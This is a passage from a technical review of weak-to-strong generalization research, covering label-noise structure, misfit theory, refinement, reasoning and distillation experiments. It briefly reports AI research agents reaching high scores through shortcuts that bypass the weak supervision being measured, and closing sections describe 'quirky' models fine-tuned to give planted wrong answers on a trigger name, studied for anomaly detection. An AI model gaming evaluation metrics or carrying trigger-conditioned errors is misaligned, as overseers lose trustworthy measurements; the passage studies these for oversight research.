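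Suppose the test data is balanced (t = 0.5) and the supervisor trained on data with a 40% minority share (a = 0.4). If the student's data also has a 40% minority share, its gain is positive, at m + 0.01M. If the share is only 10%, the gain becomes m − 0.08M, and the student does worse than its supervisor whenever M exceeds 12.5m, even with more weak labels.

A student can still gain from a biased supervisor. If a is 0.1, a student with the same mixture as the supervisor gains m + 0.16M, so its advantage grows with the separation between groups. Balancing the student's data reduces the gain to m. In this model, the supervisor's errors are smallest on data with the same mixture as its own, and a student that ignores the background learns only the average behaviour on the mixture it sees.

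Experiments on four image datasets followed this pattern. When the supervisor had trained on imbalanced data, students gained if their own data was equally imbalanced, and the gain shrank as their data became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, more balanced student data helped. These experiments trained only classification heads on frozen vision models, so they do not show that the formula holds for language models.

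Language models are also vulnerable to irrelevant features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that prominent features unrelated to the truth misled every prompting and probing method it studied. But those methods learned without labels or from easy examples, so the results do not measure what happens when a weak model supplies the labels.

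### Real annotation errors compared with simulated ones

Research on data annotation offers a more realistic comparison. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) trained the language model DeBERTa to tag parts of speech in tweets. They introduced label errors at eight rates from 0 to 20%, either by flipping labels at random or by substituting labels from human annotators who had disagreed with the final answer.

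Random label flips barely reduced accuracy on true labels, even at high rates, whereas human errors reduced it steadily as the error rate rose. For the more realistic kinds of human error, accuracy appeared to rise when the test labels contained the same kinds of mistake. The model was therefore learning errors that it repeated on new text, which random flips cannot cause.

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared several real sources of error on the same 5,885 sentences in *NoiseBench*. The task was to find and classify names, for example as people or organizations. For each source, they made simulated labels that confused the same categories at the same rates but placed the errors at random. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false names. Each arrow goes from the quality of the labels to the trained model's score.

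| Source of real errors | Real errors: labels → model | Simulated errors: labels → model | Gain, real errors | Gain, simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94.5 → 89.8 | 94.1 → 93.7 | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Crowd workers, best available label | 84.7 → 86.7 | 82.1 → 88.9 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 63.4 → 70.5 | 58.7 → 72.4 | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| Matching against databases | 68.7 → 70.8 | 60.8 → 74.5 | 2.1 | 13.7 |
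| Rules and other automatic sources | 59.6 → 65.9 | 58.8 → 63.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4 → 62.6 | 52.8 → 68.6 | 8.2 | 15.8 |

The gains average 3.5 points with real errors and 9.0 with simulated ones. These figures are approximate because the label scores come from training sentences and the model scores from test sentences. A model trained on correct labels scored 94.0, so the PGR calculated from the averages is 0.15 with real errors and 0.34 with simulated ones. An experimenter who used only simulated labels would have greatly overestimated how much the model could correct.

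The combination of rules and other automatic sources is an exception, because the model did better with the real errors than with random noise that matched their overall confusion rates. Such noise does not reproduce everything about an error source, and some real error patterns are evidently easy for a model to overcome. Label accuracy is also an unreliable guide to a source's value. Database labels were 5.3 points more accurate than the crowd's majority vote, but the resulting models scored almost the same.

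Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained the models for 100 epochs and tracked which labels they fitted. With simulated errors, the models fitted the correct labels better at first and learned the wrong ones later. With real errors, they began fitting the wrong labels immediately. Stopping at the best epoch, chosen using correct test labels, raised the average score by only 0.6 points.

This matters for theories of limited fitting, which depend on the student learning the truth before the errors. Burns and colleagues did see that order in some language model students, so it is not confined to random noise. The naming task used a different model and much more varied sources of error. Researchers apparently have to test early stopping separately for each combination of student and error source.

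### How similar are different models' errors?

*LlamBERT* (Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model's labeling errors did more damage than random flips at the same rate. Llama 2 labeled film reviews as positive or negative, with an error rate of 4.61%. A RoBERTa model trained on these labels was 94.8% accurate, compared with 96.5% when it was trained on the dataset's own labels. It was also slightly less accurate than Llama 2, which scored 95.4%.

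The dataset's labels may be part of the problem. When people reread 100 reviews that the trained model had supposedly misclassified, they agreed with the model on 45 and with the dataset on 33, and judged the rest mixed or neutral. Some of Llama 2's apparent errors may therefore have been correct answers, which makes the true error rate uncertain.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, made errors more realistic by replacing each selected label with the option that trained models most often confused with it. Replacing 20% of labels this way lowered a ModernBERT classifier's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for random replacements. Plausible wrong labels were thus more harmful than random ones, even though the mislabelled items were still chosen at random. Each result comes from a single training run on model-written data.

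A model from another family also labeled the test items and disagreed with the existing labels on 3.5% of them. In 16 of 33 disagreements about which option to choose, it picked the confusable alternative. The simulation therefore captured some, but not all, of the structure of real model disagreements.

The location of errors matters too. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) shows theoretically that classifiers tolerate errors spread evenly over the inputs but can fail when a few errors cluster near a decision boundary. Such errors can move the boundary, whereas errors far from it are usually outnumbered by correct labels.

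There may be no standard weak-model error to simulate. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested three sets of model-made labels on each of four datasets and found no common error pattern. Methods for resisting bad labels worked best when they targeted the annotating model's particular mistakes.

### Do weak models err like people?

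*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes human labeling errors caused by ambiguous items, by annotators' consistent tendencies, and by unstable factors within a person, such as a lapse of attention. Only errors of the last kind closely resemble random flips. Asking more people to label each item removes many individual slips, but not a misunderstanding they share. In the tweet data that Chong and colleagues used, the crowd's majority vote still differed from the experts' labels on about 20% of the words.

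Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used two kinds of weak supervisor: small language models, and people given one to two minutes to answer each instruction. One person, asked to explain a "random forest", a machine learning method, described an actual forest. They describe both the models' and the people's errors as systematic, with causes such as faulty reasoning and social bias, but did not compare these errors with random ones at the same rate.

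A Llama model with 70 billion parameters learned from 1,000 of these answers. Workers preferred the model's answers to the human ones, with at least moderate confidence, on more than 20% of the questions, so a model can evidently correct some human errors. However, Ye and colleagues caution that time pressure may not imitate a lack of ability. A hurried person might correct a mistake given more time, but someone who has never heard of the machine learning method in question would probably repeat it.

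*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that people find difficult, which is to judge which of two blog posts is more likely to be by a man. Annotators were 60% accurate on the test items, while a model given correct examples reached about 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. But those 48 labels were only 53.8% accurate, or roughly 26 right and 22 wrong. Even random errors at that rate would have left very little information, so we can learn little from the failure about the pattern of human errors.

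*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied hate speech on TikTok and found that classifiers trained on language model labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. Classifiers were over 90% confident in 2–14% of their errors when trained on human labels, 11–30% when trained on labels from a GPT model and 21–39% when trained on labels from a Qwen model. One possible reason is that a model makes the same mistake more consistently than a group of people does, which gives the student a clearer pattern to learn.

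None of these studies compares random, weak-model and human errors at the same accuracy. *NoiseBench* comes closest, but its real error rates range from 5.5% to 45.6%, so it cannot show whether human errors or GPT-3.5's are harder to overcome. It does show that either kind can be harder to overcome than a simulated version with nearly the same error rate.

### What a random-noise test can tell a theorist

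Random label flips make several of the theories' assumptions true by construction. One is expansion, which assumes that wrongly labelled items have correctly labelled neighbours. If an item has ten neighbours of the same class and the experimenter flips 30% of labels independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 0.000006. A student's success in this experiment is therefore no evidence that a real supervisor's errors have correctly labelled neighbours.

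Random noise can also make the misfit relation look nearly exact when realizability fails, although the relation may be less accurate with real errors. Let ε again be the smallest possible squared error of a linear student that cannot represent the truth exactly. With independent random noise and unlimited data, the student's gain falls short of the misfit by exactly 2ε. With a fixed supervisor, the shortfall can reach the earlier limit of 2√(ε × misfit). If ε is 0.01 and the misfit is 0.49, the shortfall is 0.02 with random noise and can be as large as 0.14 with a fixed supervisor.

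A student cannot learn to predict random label flips on new items, so tests of limited fitting that use them leave out the main danger, which is that the student learns the supervisor's errors. An experimenter with enough held-out noisy labels can therefore find the most accurate stopping point. Burns and colleagues could not do this with a real supervisor's labels.

A failure under random noise is more informative than a success. If a student cannot improve on labels with unpredictable errors, its representation, the training method or the number of labels is probably inadequate, and patterned errors at the same rate are unlikely to be easier. To use random flips as a control, an experimenter can train one student on a weak model's labels and another on randomly flipped labels with the same accuracy in each class. Since the error rates match, any consistent difference between the students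 comes from which items the weak model gets wrong.

Experimenters can also use some true labels to train a probe that predicts, from the strong model's activations, which weak labels are wrong. If the probe had plenty of training data and still did no better than chance on new items, random noise would be a reasonable substitute for the weak model's errors with that kind of student. If it did much better than chance, the student could learn the errors too, and a theory tested only on random flips would still need a test on the weak model's own labels.

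## Do the predictions hold for generation, reasoning and preferences?

In almost all the tests so far, the student chose from a short list of answers, but deployed language models mostly write text, including explanations and worked calculations. The main theorems do not directly cover text generation, and most experiments on it measure only the student's final performance.

### What changes when the output is a text

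On a two-class task, when the strong student disagrees with its weak supervisor, the student has either corrected an error or introduced one. With free text, two good explanations rarely match word for word, and two wrong solutions can contain errors in different places. A researcher has to decide whether "the same output" means the same words, the same steps or the same final answer, and each choice gives a different disagreement rate.

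Errors also build up across steps. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 95% of the time, independently, finishes without an error 60% of the time. At 97% per step, this rises to 74%. A theory that correctly predicted the two-point gain per step could look badly wrong if tested on final answers, where the gain is 14 points.

The scores that go into the PGR, including the ceiling, depend on how solutions are graded and how many attempts are allowed. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) had GPT-4o check the steps of solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one batch of solutions by Llama2-7B, 89.8% had the right final answer but only 72.5% had no errors in their steps. Of two Llama2-70B students supervised by Gemma-2B, one solved 60.1% of the test problems with its single most likely solution and 80.1% within ten random attempts. The other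 solved 56.0% and 85.1%, so which student has the higher PGR depends on which score is used.

### Two ways to define misfit for a solution

One way to extend misfit to text is to use the loss per token. If the supervisor's solution to problem x consists of tokens y₁ to y_T, and s is the student's probability for the next token, then

loss per token = −(1/T) × Σ log s(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's texts minimizes this quantity. Subtracting the part that reflects uncertainty in the supervisor's wording leaves a KL divergence, as with soft labels. The other option is to ignore the wording and count how often the two models' final answers differ.

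The two definitions can rank the same solutions in opposite orders. In one problem from Yang and colleagues' paper, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model overlooked "twice" and answered 15. The student found the correct answer, 25, once by arithmetic and once with algebra. The wrong solution reads much like the arithmetic one, while the two correct solutions look quite different from each other.

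Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.9 to 49 tokens of a 50-token wrong solution and 0.01 to the one token where the error occurs. The average loss per token is 0.20. If the student gives a probability of 0.5 to every token of a correct solution in unfamiliar wording, the average loss is 0.69. By this measure the student is closer to the wrong solution, even though it rejects that solution and agrees with the correct one's answer.

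The two kinds of misfit are related in one direction. Every solution leads to one final answer, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so

KL between final answers ≤ KL between whole solutions

A student that matches its supervisor on whole solutions also matches it on final answers, but it can match the answers without matching the solutions. Training on solutions minimizes the mismatch on whole solutions, which is the larger of the two, and the student that fits the solutions best may not fit the answers best. The projection argument behind the misfit theorem therefore does not carry over to final answers. It could still apply to whole solutions, but the "truth" would then have to be a probability distribution over all acceptable solutions, which no dataset provides.

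Yang and colleagues found that training sets with the same final answers can produce models of very different accuracy. They trained one copy of Llama2-70B on the supervisor's solutions and another on the strong model's own solutions, keeping only problems on which the two final answers matched. In a second round, the two copies wrote new solutions, which the researchers filtered in the same way, so the two training sets in each round contained the same problems with the same answers. With Gemma-2B as supervisor, the first copy ended at 45.0% on GSM8K and the second at 60.1%. With Mistral-7B, they ended at 66.7% and 66.6%. The researchers recorded the accuracy of the training solutions but not the student's loss on them, so the experiment does not show whether misfit per token would have predicted the difference.

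### A theory in which direct training carries over errors

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as personas or styles of explanation. The strong model already uses the desired concept, but only some of the time. The supervisor always uses it but is less accurate. In the paper's running example, the supervisor is Falcon-7B, which answers questions as a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in a film, it answered in convincing pirate talk but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

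In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function with its own coefficients. The student trains directly on the weak labels, with a pull of strength η back towards the original strong model. Its expected error is at least

[ε_w² + η²ε₀² + η(1 − α)(1 − b)] / (1 + η)²

Here ε_w² is the supervisor's squared error and ε₀² is the original strong model's. α is the weight that the original model gives to the desired concept, and b measures how well the supervisor's coefficients match the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The student's error is at least as large as its supervisor's when η is zero, and is close to the original model's when η is very large.

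The theorem allows a gain but rules out reaching the truth by collecting more weak labels. For example, if both squared errors are 0.5, α and b are 0.5 and η is 1, the lower limit is 0.31, which is below the supervisor's error. The theorem is also compatible with the misfit theory. The student here can represent any linear function, including the supervisor's, so without the pull its misfit would be zero and the misfit theory would also predict no gain.

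Somerstep and colleagues propose a method called refinement to avoid the problem:

1. Put several questions with the supervisor's answers into the prompt of the unmodified strong model, followed by a new training question.
2. Record the strong model's answer, which should imitate the style of the examples but draw on the strong model's own knowledge.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on the recorded answers, without the examples.

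They prove that the student's error is at most of the order of

dσ²/n + Σ (α_k/α) × exp(−mb²/(36σ²))

where d is the input dimension, σ² the noise, n the number of relabelled questions and m the number of examples in the prompt. The sum runs over the undesired concepts, whose weights are α_k. If b halves, the prompt needs four times as many examples. The proof assumes that the model treats these examples as independent observations, which Somerstep and colleagues call a strong assumption.

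Burns and colleagues had found some support for the first step. On seven language tasks, showing their largest students five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better.

### Personas, mathematics and explanations

Somerstep and colleagues tested refinement on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, with supervisors of up to about seven billion parameters. The students learned to talk like a pirate, solve maths problems or explain science with analogies. For the pirate task, GPT-4o graded each answer's content and style separately, from 1 to 10.

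Direct training on the weak answers taught the model the persona but lowered its content scores well below those of the untouched model, and worse supervisors lowered them further. With refinement, content scores stayed close to or above the untouched model's. Results on the explanation task were similar. The table compares refinement with versions of two older methods, using GPT-4o-mini's reported scores averaged over four supervisors. The first method, the chain, used GPT-3.5-Turbo as an intermediate model. The second, mixed training, replaced the confidence loss because outsiders could not change OpenAI's training loss. It paired every question with both a weak answer and the strong model's own.

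| Method | TruthfulQA: content | TruthfulQA: style | AlpacaEval: content | AlpacaEval: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Chain | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Mixed training | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

A grader who judged only style would rate the chain at least as highly as refinement, so a single value of performance gap recovered (PGR) could not describe these results.

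In mathematics, direct training did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo with any of three supervisors and often made it much worse, while refinement improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement beat direct training but improved only slightly on the original model. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats a strong model that has had no weak supervision, which is a stricter standard than a positive PGR.

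The experiments could have contradicted the theory if direct training had left accuracy intact. But they measured only final scores, and many other theories also predict that training on poor answers would damage a well-trained chat model. A test of the mixture assumption would check whether answers in the wrong style become exponentially rarer as examples are added to the prompt.

### How much error does refinement leave?

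A follow-up paper with several of the same authors, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable to refinement. It proves that both direct training and refinement leave an error that more training questions cannot remove. If the strong model infers the right persona from its prompt 95% of the time, 5% of the refined answers will be in a wrong persona, however many questions it relabels. The earlier theorem is consistent with this, because its second term shrinks only when the prompt contains more examples.

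They also describe a procedure without this error. It estimates the strong model's separate concepts, finds the one that best matches the weak data, and keeps the strong model's version of it. This works only if the concepts can be told apart and the supervisor's version of each concept resembles the right one more than any other. They present the procedure as an ideal that may be impractical for tasks such as mathematics.

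Their test again used GPT-4o-mini and personas. They treated the base model as a mixture of one desirable and one undesirable persona, clustered its answers, and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas direct training reduced accuracy and refinement transferred the persona only partly. This agrees with all three predictions, but two easily distinguished personas are a favourable case. The experiment does not show that the knowledge and errors in ordinary text separate into a few such concepts.

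### Filtering solutions to maths problems

Yang and colleagues ran an early test on reasoning, using models far less capable than current ones. They used the filter described above, which keeps a problem only if the supervisor and the strong model reach the same final answer. The table shows the PGR for Llama2-70B.

| Supervisor | GSM8K, all weak solutions | GSM8K, best filtered student | MATH, all weak solutions | MATH, best filtered student |
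|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.08 | 0.75 | −0.26 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Ordinary training recovered much less of the performance gap here than on most language classification tasks. The one negative value is weak evidence of harm, because it comes from a difference of eight questions on a 500-question test. The filtered results are somewhat inflated because they use the best of several students.

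In a second stage, the student compared the supervisor's solutions with its own and learned to prefer those whose answer it gave most often. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.5 points with Gemma-2B as supervisor and by 3.6 points with Llama2-7B. With Llama2-7B, pairs made only from the student's own solutions brought no improvement. The supervisor's mistakes were therefore useful as examples of what to avoid, a role they do not have in theories where the student fits every weak label. On the hardest MATH problems, the resulting students beat the strong ceiling. The paper reports the accuracy of the filtered solutions but does not test any theory's assumptions.

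*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) fine-tunes strong students on long solutions written by weaker models that have already learned to reason step by step. It varies whether the supervisor's final answer is correct. If students gained as much from wrong solutions as from correct ones, they would mainly be learning how to reason at length, and neither label accuracy nor disagreement on answers would predict their gains.

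### When to trust the supervisor

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used true labels on related data to train a filter that predicts which answers are trustworthy, based on the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of each answer. They then trained the student on the weak labels that the filter rated most trustworthy.

| Task | Source of true labels for the filter | AUC of the filter | Correct labels among those kept |
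|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 0.92 | 98% |
| Competition mathematics | MATH, an easier set | 0.83 | 69% |
| Chess puzzles | Separate puzzles from the same collection | 0.91 | 95% |

With the filter, the largest OLMo2 student recovered 96% of the possible improvement over its untrained score, compared with only 12% under ordinary training. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, training on filtered labels from a supervisor with 4.3% accuracy raised a four-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 10.9% to 22.0%. Unfiltered labels raised it to 19.6%, and true labels to 22.9%.

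On chess, several students did better than the ceiling model. The last column below uses the puzzles that the filter selected but replaces the supervisor's moves with the official solutions.

| Student, supervised by Qwen3-0.6B | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels, random puzzles | True labels, selected puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 24.8% |
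| 4B | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 36.2% |
| 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 43.6% |

The supervisor scored 6.9%, so the 14B student's PGR is 1.13 with the usual ceiling and 1.01 with a ceiling trained on the same puzzles. Most of the student's advantage over the usual ceiling therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easy puzzles, but training on randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty lowered the student's score to 35.9%, so easiness alone does not explain the result. A chess engine also rated some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves above the official solution.

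Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured the filter's accuracy as well as the final score, but not misfit, expansion or realizability. The filter's accuracy shows that the supervisor's errors follow a pattern that can be detected from the supervisor's activations. However, the student might not be able to detect this pattern, so the result does not show whether it could learn the errors. The filter also worked poorly when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

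### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes its own solutions and a program rewards correct final answers. This takes a lot of compute for large models, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small model that has already had this training and uses it to improve larger ones.

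They first tried plain imitation, in which the student writes solutions and learns to match the supervisor's probabilities at every token. This minimizes KL(student‖supervisor), the direction of KL divergence that Mulgund and Pabbaraju's misfit theorem requires. A seven-billion-parameter student fell from 56.7% to about 50% on AIME 2024, slightly below its supervisor's 51.3%. The theorem compares the student only with its supervisor, so it does not rule out a drop from the student's own starting accuracy. The small shortfall against the supervisor means little, because the test has only 30 problems and the theorem concerns loss rather than accuracy.

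Their own method transfers only what reinforcement learning changed in the small model. In its idealized form, the student ends up with

new probability ∝ student's old probability × (supervisor after / supervisor before)^(1/α)

where α now controls how far the student may move. Suppose training raised the supervisor's probability of a right answer from 0.2 to 0.5, and the student starts at 0.6. Imitation would pull the student down to 0.5. With α = 1, the new method multiplies its odds of being right by four, which gives 0.86.

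| Student | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B were better than the supervisor from the start and still improved. Theories that assume the student fits the supervisor's labels do not describe this method, because the student is not trained to match them. Feng and colleagues studied when the transferred signal tracks accuracy, but did not test the misfit relation. Plain imitation would be convenient for testing it, because the training loss already estimates the misfit.

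In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the student receives verifiable rewards directly, and the weak teacher only strengthens part of each update. The verifier and the student's capacity, rather than the teacher's ability, therefore limit what the student can achieve.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, come closer to testing a mechanism, although their supervision does not come from a weaker model. They replaced some of the correct answers used for rewards with the student's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen students kept improving in maths and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama students did worse once half were wrong. Llama's training rewards rose almost equally fast at every error rate, which suggests it fitted wrong answers as easily as right ones.

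The speed of fitting also mattered when rewards were correct. When trained on only eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach its maximum reward, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on a separate test. Llama3.2-3B took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. This resembles limited fitting, because the student that fit its training signal more slowly improved more on new problems. Llama's reasoning also often failed to support its correct answers, as judged by a language model. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so variety did not explain Qwen's larger gain.

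To test the cause, Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama model further pretraining on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. The model then fitted the training data more slowly, its reasoning supported its answers more often, and it improved even when 70% of the answers used to compute rewards were wrong. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning was much less effective. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation, but the worked solutions all had verified answers, so the model received much correct supervision before the weak supervision began.

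These results also make the filtered maths results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues less surprising. Their students were Qwen models too, and 69% of the labels were correct, so the students' success is weak evidence that the filter helped.

### Preferences

Burns and colleagues found that extra training on conversation text raised the PGR of reward models by 10 to 20 points. They suggest that this training made the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model, much as training on product reviews leads a model to represent sentiment. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the responses in that text, which may have given the student information that a weak supervisor could not provide.

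The experiment measured only accuracy and PGR. Training probes on true preferences before and after the extra training would show whether the extra training made the concept more linearly available. Awano and Suzuki assume that the true reward is a sum of separate terms, one per task. This assumption also needs testing, since a rater may value detail only when an answer is correct.

In the study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents searched for methods on a chat preference dataset, and several of the methods they found use ideas from the theories.

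| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised probe with evolutionary search | Finds a direction in the student's activations without labels and favours examples where it agrees with the weak label | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | Combines the untrained student's preferences with an estimate of when the supervisor errs | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representation | 0.75 |
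| Curriculum | Trains first on the labels the supervisor is most confident about | 0.68 |

The first method relies on something like linear availability. The overlap method favours examples whose neighbours have the same weak label, so, like the neighbourhood checks of Chan and colleagues, it would also give a high score to a group of similar errors. The agents were optimising the final PGR, and a high PGR does not confirm the idea that inspired a method.

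The method that failed on code relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate on code than in maths. Wen and colleagues tried the method with posterior labels on Claude Sonnet 4, but the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the supervisor. Both methods evidently need a student that already knows a lot about the task and can express that knowledge.

Some high scores did not depend on weak supervision. In maths, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. A control with randomly shuffled weak labels would expose such shortcuts, because a method that used the supervisor's information should then lose its gain. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, so it would be cheap to run this control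 on the best methods and measure their misfit.

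## What do experiments with a planted ground truth show?

When a theory's prediction fails on an ordinary dataset, several of its assumptions may be wrong at once, as in the GPT-2 tests of the misfit theorem. An experimenter who plants the ground truth, by building the target into the data or the model, can put the target inside or outside what the student can represent while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment shows what happens when a model does or doesn't satisfy an assumption, but not whether real language models satisfy it.

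### Gain and misfit with a known target

Charikar and colleagues used a random five-layer network as the true representation. It turns eight input numbers into 16 features, and each task is a random weighted sum of those features. The weak model was a two-layer network and the strong model an eight-layer one. Both learned their own 16 features from ten pretraining tasks with 2,000 examples each, and the researchers then froze those features. For each of 100 new tasks, they trained the weak model's output layer on 2,000 true labels and the strong model's on 2,000 labels from the weak model.

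In a second version, the student received the true features, which made every task realizable. In a third, both models were copies of the true network with random noise added to the weights, five times as much for the weak model. In all three versions, the gain in squared loss almost exactly equaled the misfit.

With the true features, this result follows from algebra if the student has enough labels, so that version mainly checks the code. The other two are more informative because the student could only approximate the target. Let ε again be the average squared size of the part of the truth that the student cannot represent, and let u be the same quantity for the supervisor's error. For a linear student that fits the weak labels as well as it can,

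gain = u − ε

and, if the two unrepresentable parts are uncorrelated,

misfit = u + ε

Gain and misfit are therefore nearly equal when ε is much smaller than u, that is, when the student discards much more error than truth.

Charikar and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. The misfit then measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor, and the plot was a mirror image of the original. This happened because a nearly perfect supervisor has almost no error to discard, so u is close to zero, the misfit is ε and the gain is −ε. Swapping the noise levels of the two perturbed copies had the same effect.

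The student can also be the weaker model even when it is the larger network. When Charikar and colleagues cut pretraining from 20,000 examples to 1,250, the misfit again measured a loss. They attribute this to the two-layer teacher learning better features than the eight-layer student when data is scarce.

The relation between gain and misfit was less sensitive to convexity. Adding a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the output layer makes the student's set of functions non-convex, so the theorem no longer applies, but the gain still matched the misfit closely.

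These simulations were also favourable to the theory because the pretraining tasks came from the same family as the test tasks, so pretraining supplied the right kind of features. Charikar and colleagues used a single random seed, so their results within each version come from one true network and one pair of models.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju repeated the simulation for classification with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes, using 100 heads and the reversed KL objective. Gain and misfit again nearly matched, but the relation was noisier with 100 classes. They connect this noise to their theorem's error term, which is proportional to √(c/k) for c classes and k heads. In this experiment, √(c/k) rises from 0.14 to 1. But the number of weak labels stayed at 2,000 while the weights in each head increased from 16 to 1,584, so a shortage of labels could also have caused the noise. Varying the number of heads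 and the number of labels separately at 100 classes would distinguish these explanations.

### Finding a direction within a known subspace

The student in these simulations has fixed features, unlike the reward model of Awano and Suzuki. In their theory, each task depends on a single direction in the input space. For each task, pretraining has given the student a subspace that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. The weak model specializes in one task and has nearly found that task's direction. Its labels supply information about where in the subspace the direction lies.

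Awano and Suzuki prove that the student needs on the order of s^(3/2) training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the dimension of the subspace. This number does not depend on the dimension of the full input space. The theorem guarantees that the student finds the direction only as accurately as the weak supervisor's errors allow. They say the student surpasses its specialist supervisor because it learns the task and keeps features for other tasks, which the supervisor never had. The proof covers only the directions of the features, not the accuracy of the final reward predictions, so it does not show that the student outperforms the supervisor on the supervisor's own task.

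The simulation had 1,024 input dimensions, subspaces of 128 dimensions and two tasks whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.3. The weak model was a noisy version of the true function with only three neurons. The student trained on its labels for 10,000 steps. By then, the target neurons that had started with suitable signs and enough alignment had reached a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the target direction, while neurons for the other task had stayed at about 1.0 with their own direction. In a comparison run on true labels, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other task had drifted to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the target direction.

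This agrees with the theory, but the two runs differed in more than their labels. Most inputs in the weak-to-strong run came from the target subspace, whereas inputs in the comparison run came from all 1,024 dimensions. The weak labels also went through a nonlinear transformation that speeds up learning. Training on true labels with the same inputs and transformation would show whether the weak labels contributed to the advantage.

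The comparison also doesn't show how much the neurons forget, because the plots for true-label training track only alignment with the target direction. The two directions are similar enough that a neuron with an alignment of 0.8 to one can have an alignment of up to 0.81 to the other. The drifting neurons must have lost some of their original alignment, but not necessarily most of it.

### Language models with planted knowledge

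Researchers have planted knowledge in language models too, mostly to study problems other than weak-to-strong training. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contains "Bob", such as accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The experimenters therefore know the exact rule behind every planted error.

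A student can evidently learn errors like these while the right answers remain linearly available in its activations. On hard questions, linear probes trained on the models' activations with true labels had an AUC of 0.862 in Bob's prompts and 0.867 in Alice's. But these models also trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have kept the right answers available, and a weak-to-strong student has no such examples. The labels also didn't come from a weaker model, so this was not a weak-to-strong test.

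Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced "Alice" and "Bob" with 16 names of each kind, because a detector could succeed just by recognizing "Alice". During fine-tuning, their models often learned the right answers first and the planted mistakes later. In five model-dataset combinations, the validation loss rose substantially before the model had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. Limited fitting requires this order of learning, but the evidence for it is weak because all of Alice's labels and some of Bob's were correct, so right answers were probably more common in the training data.

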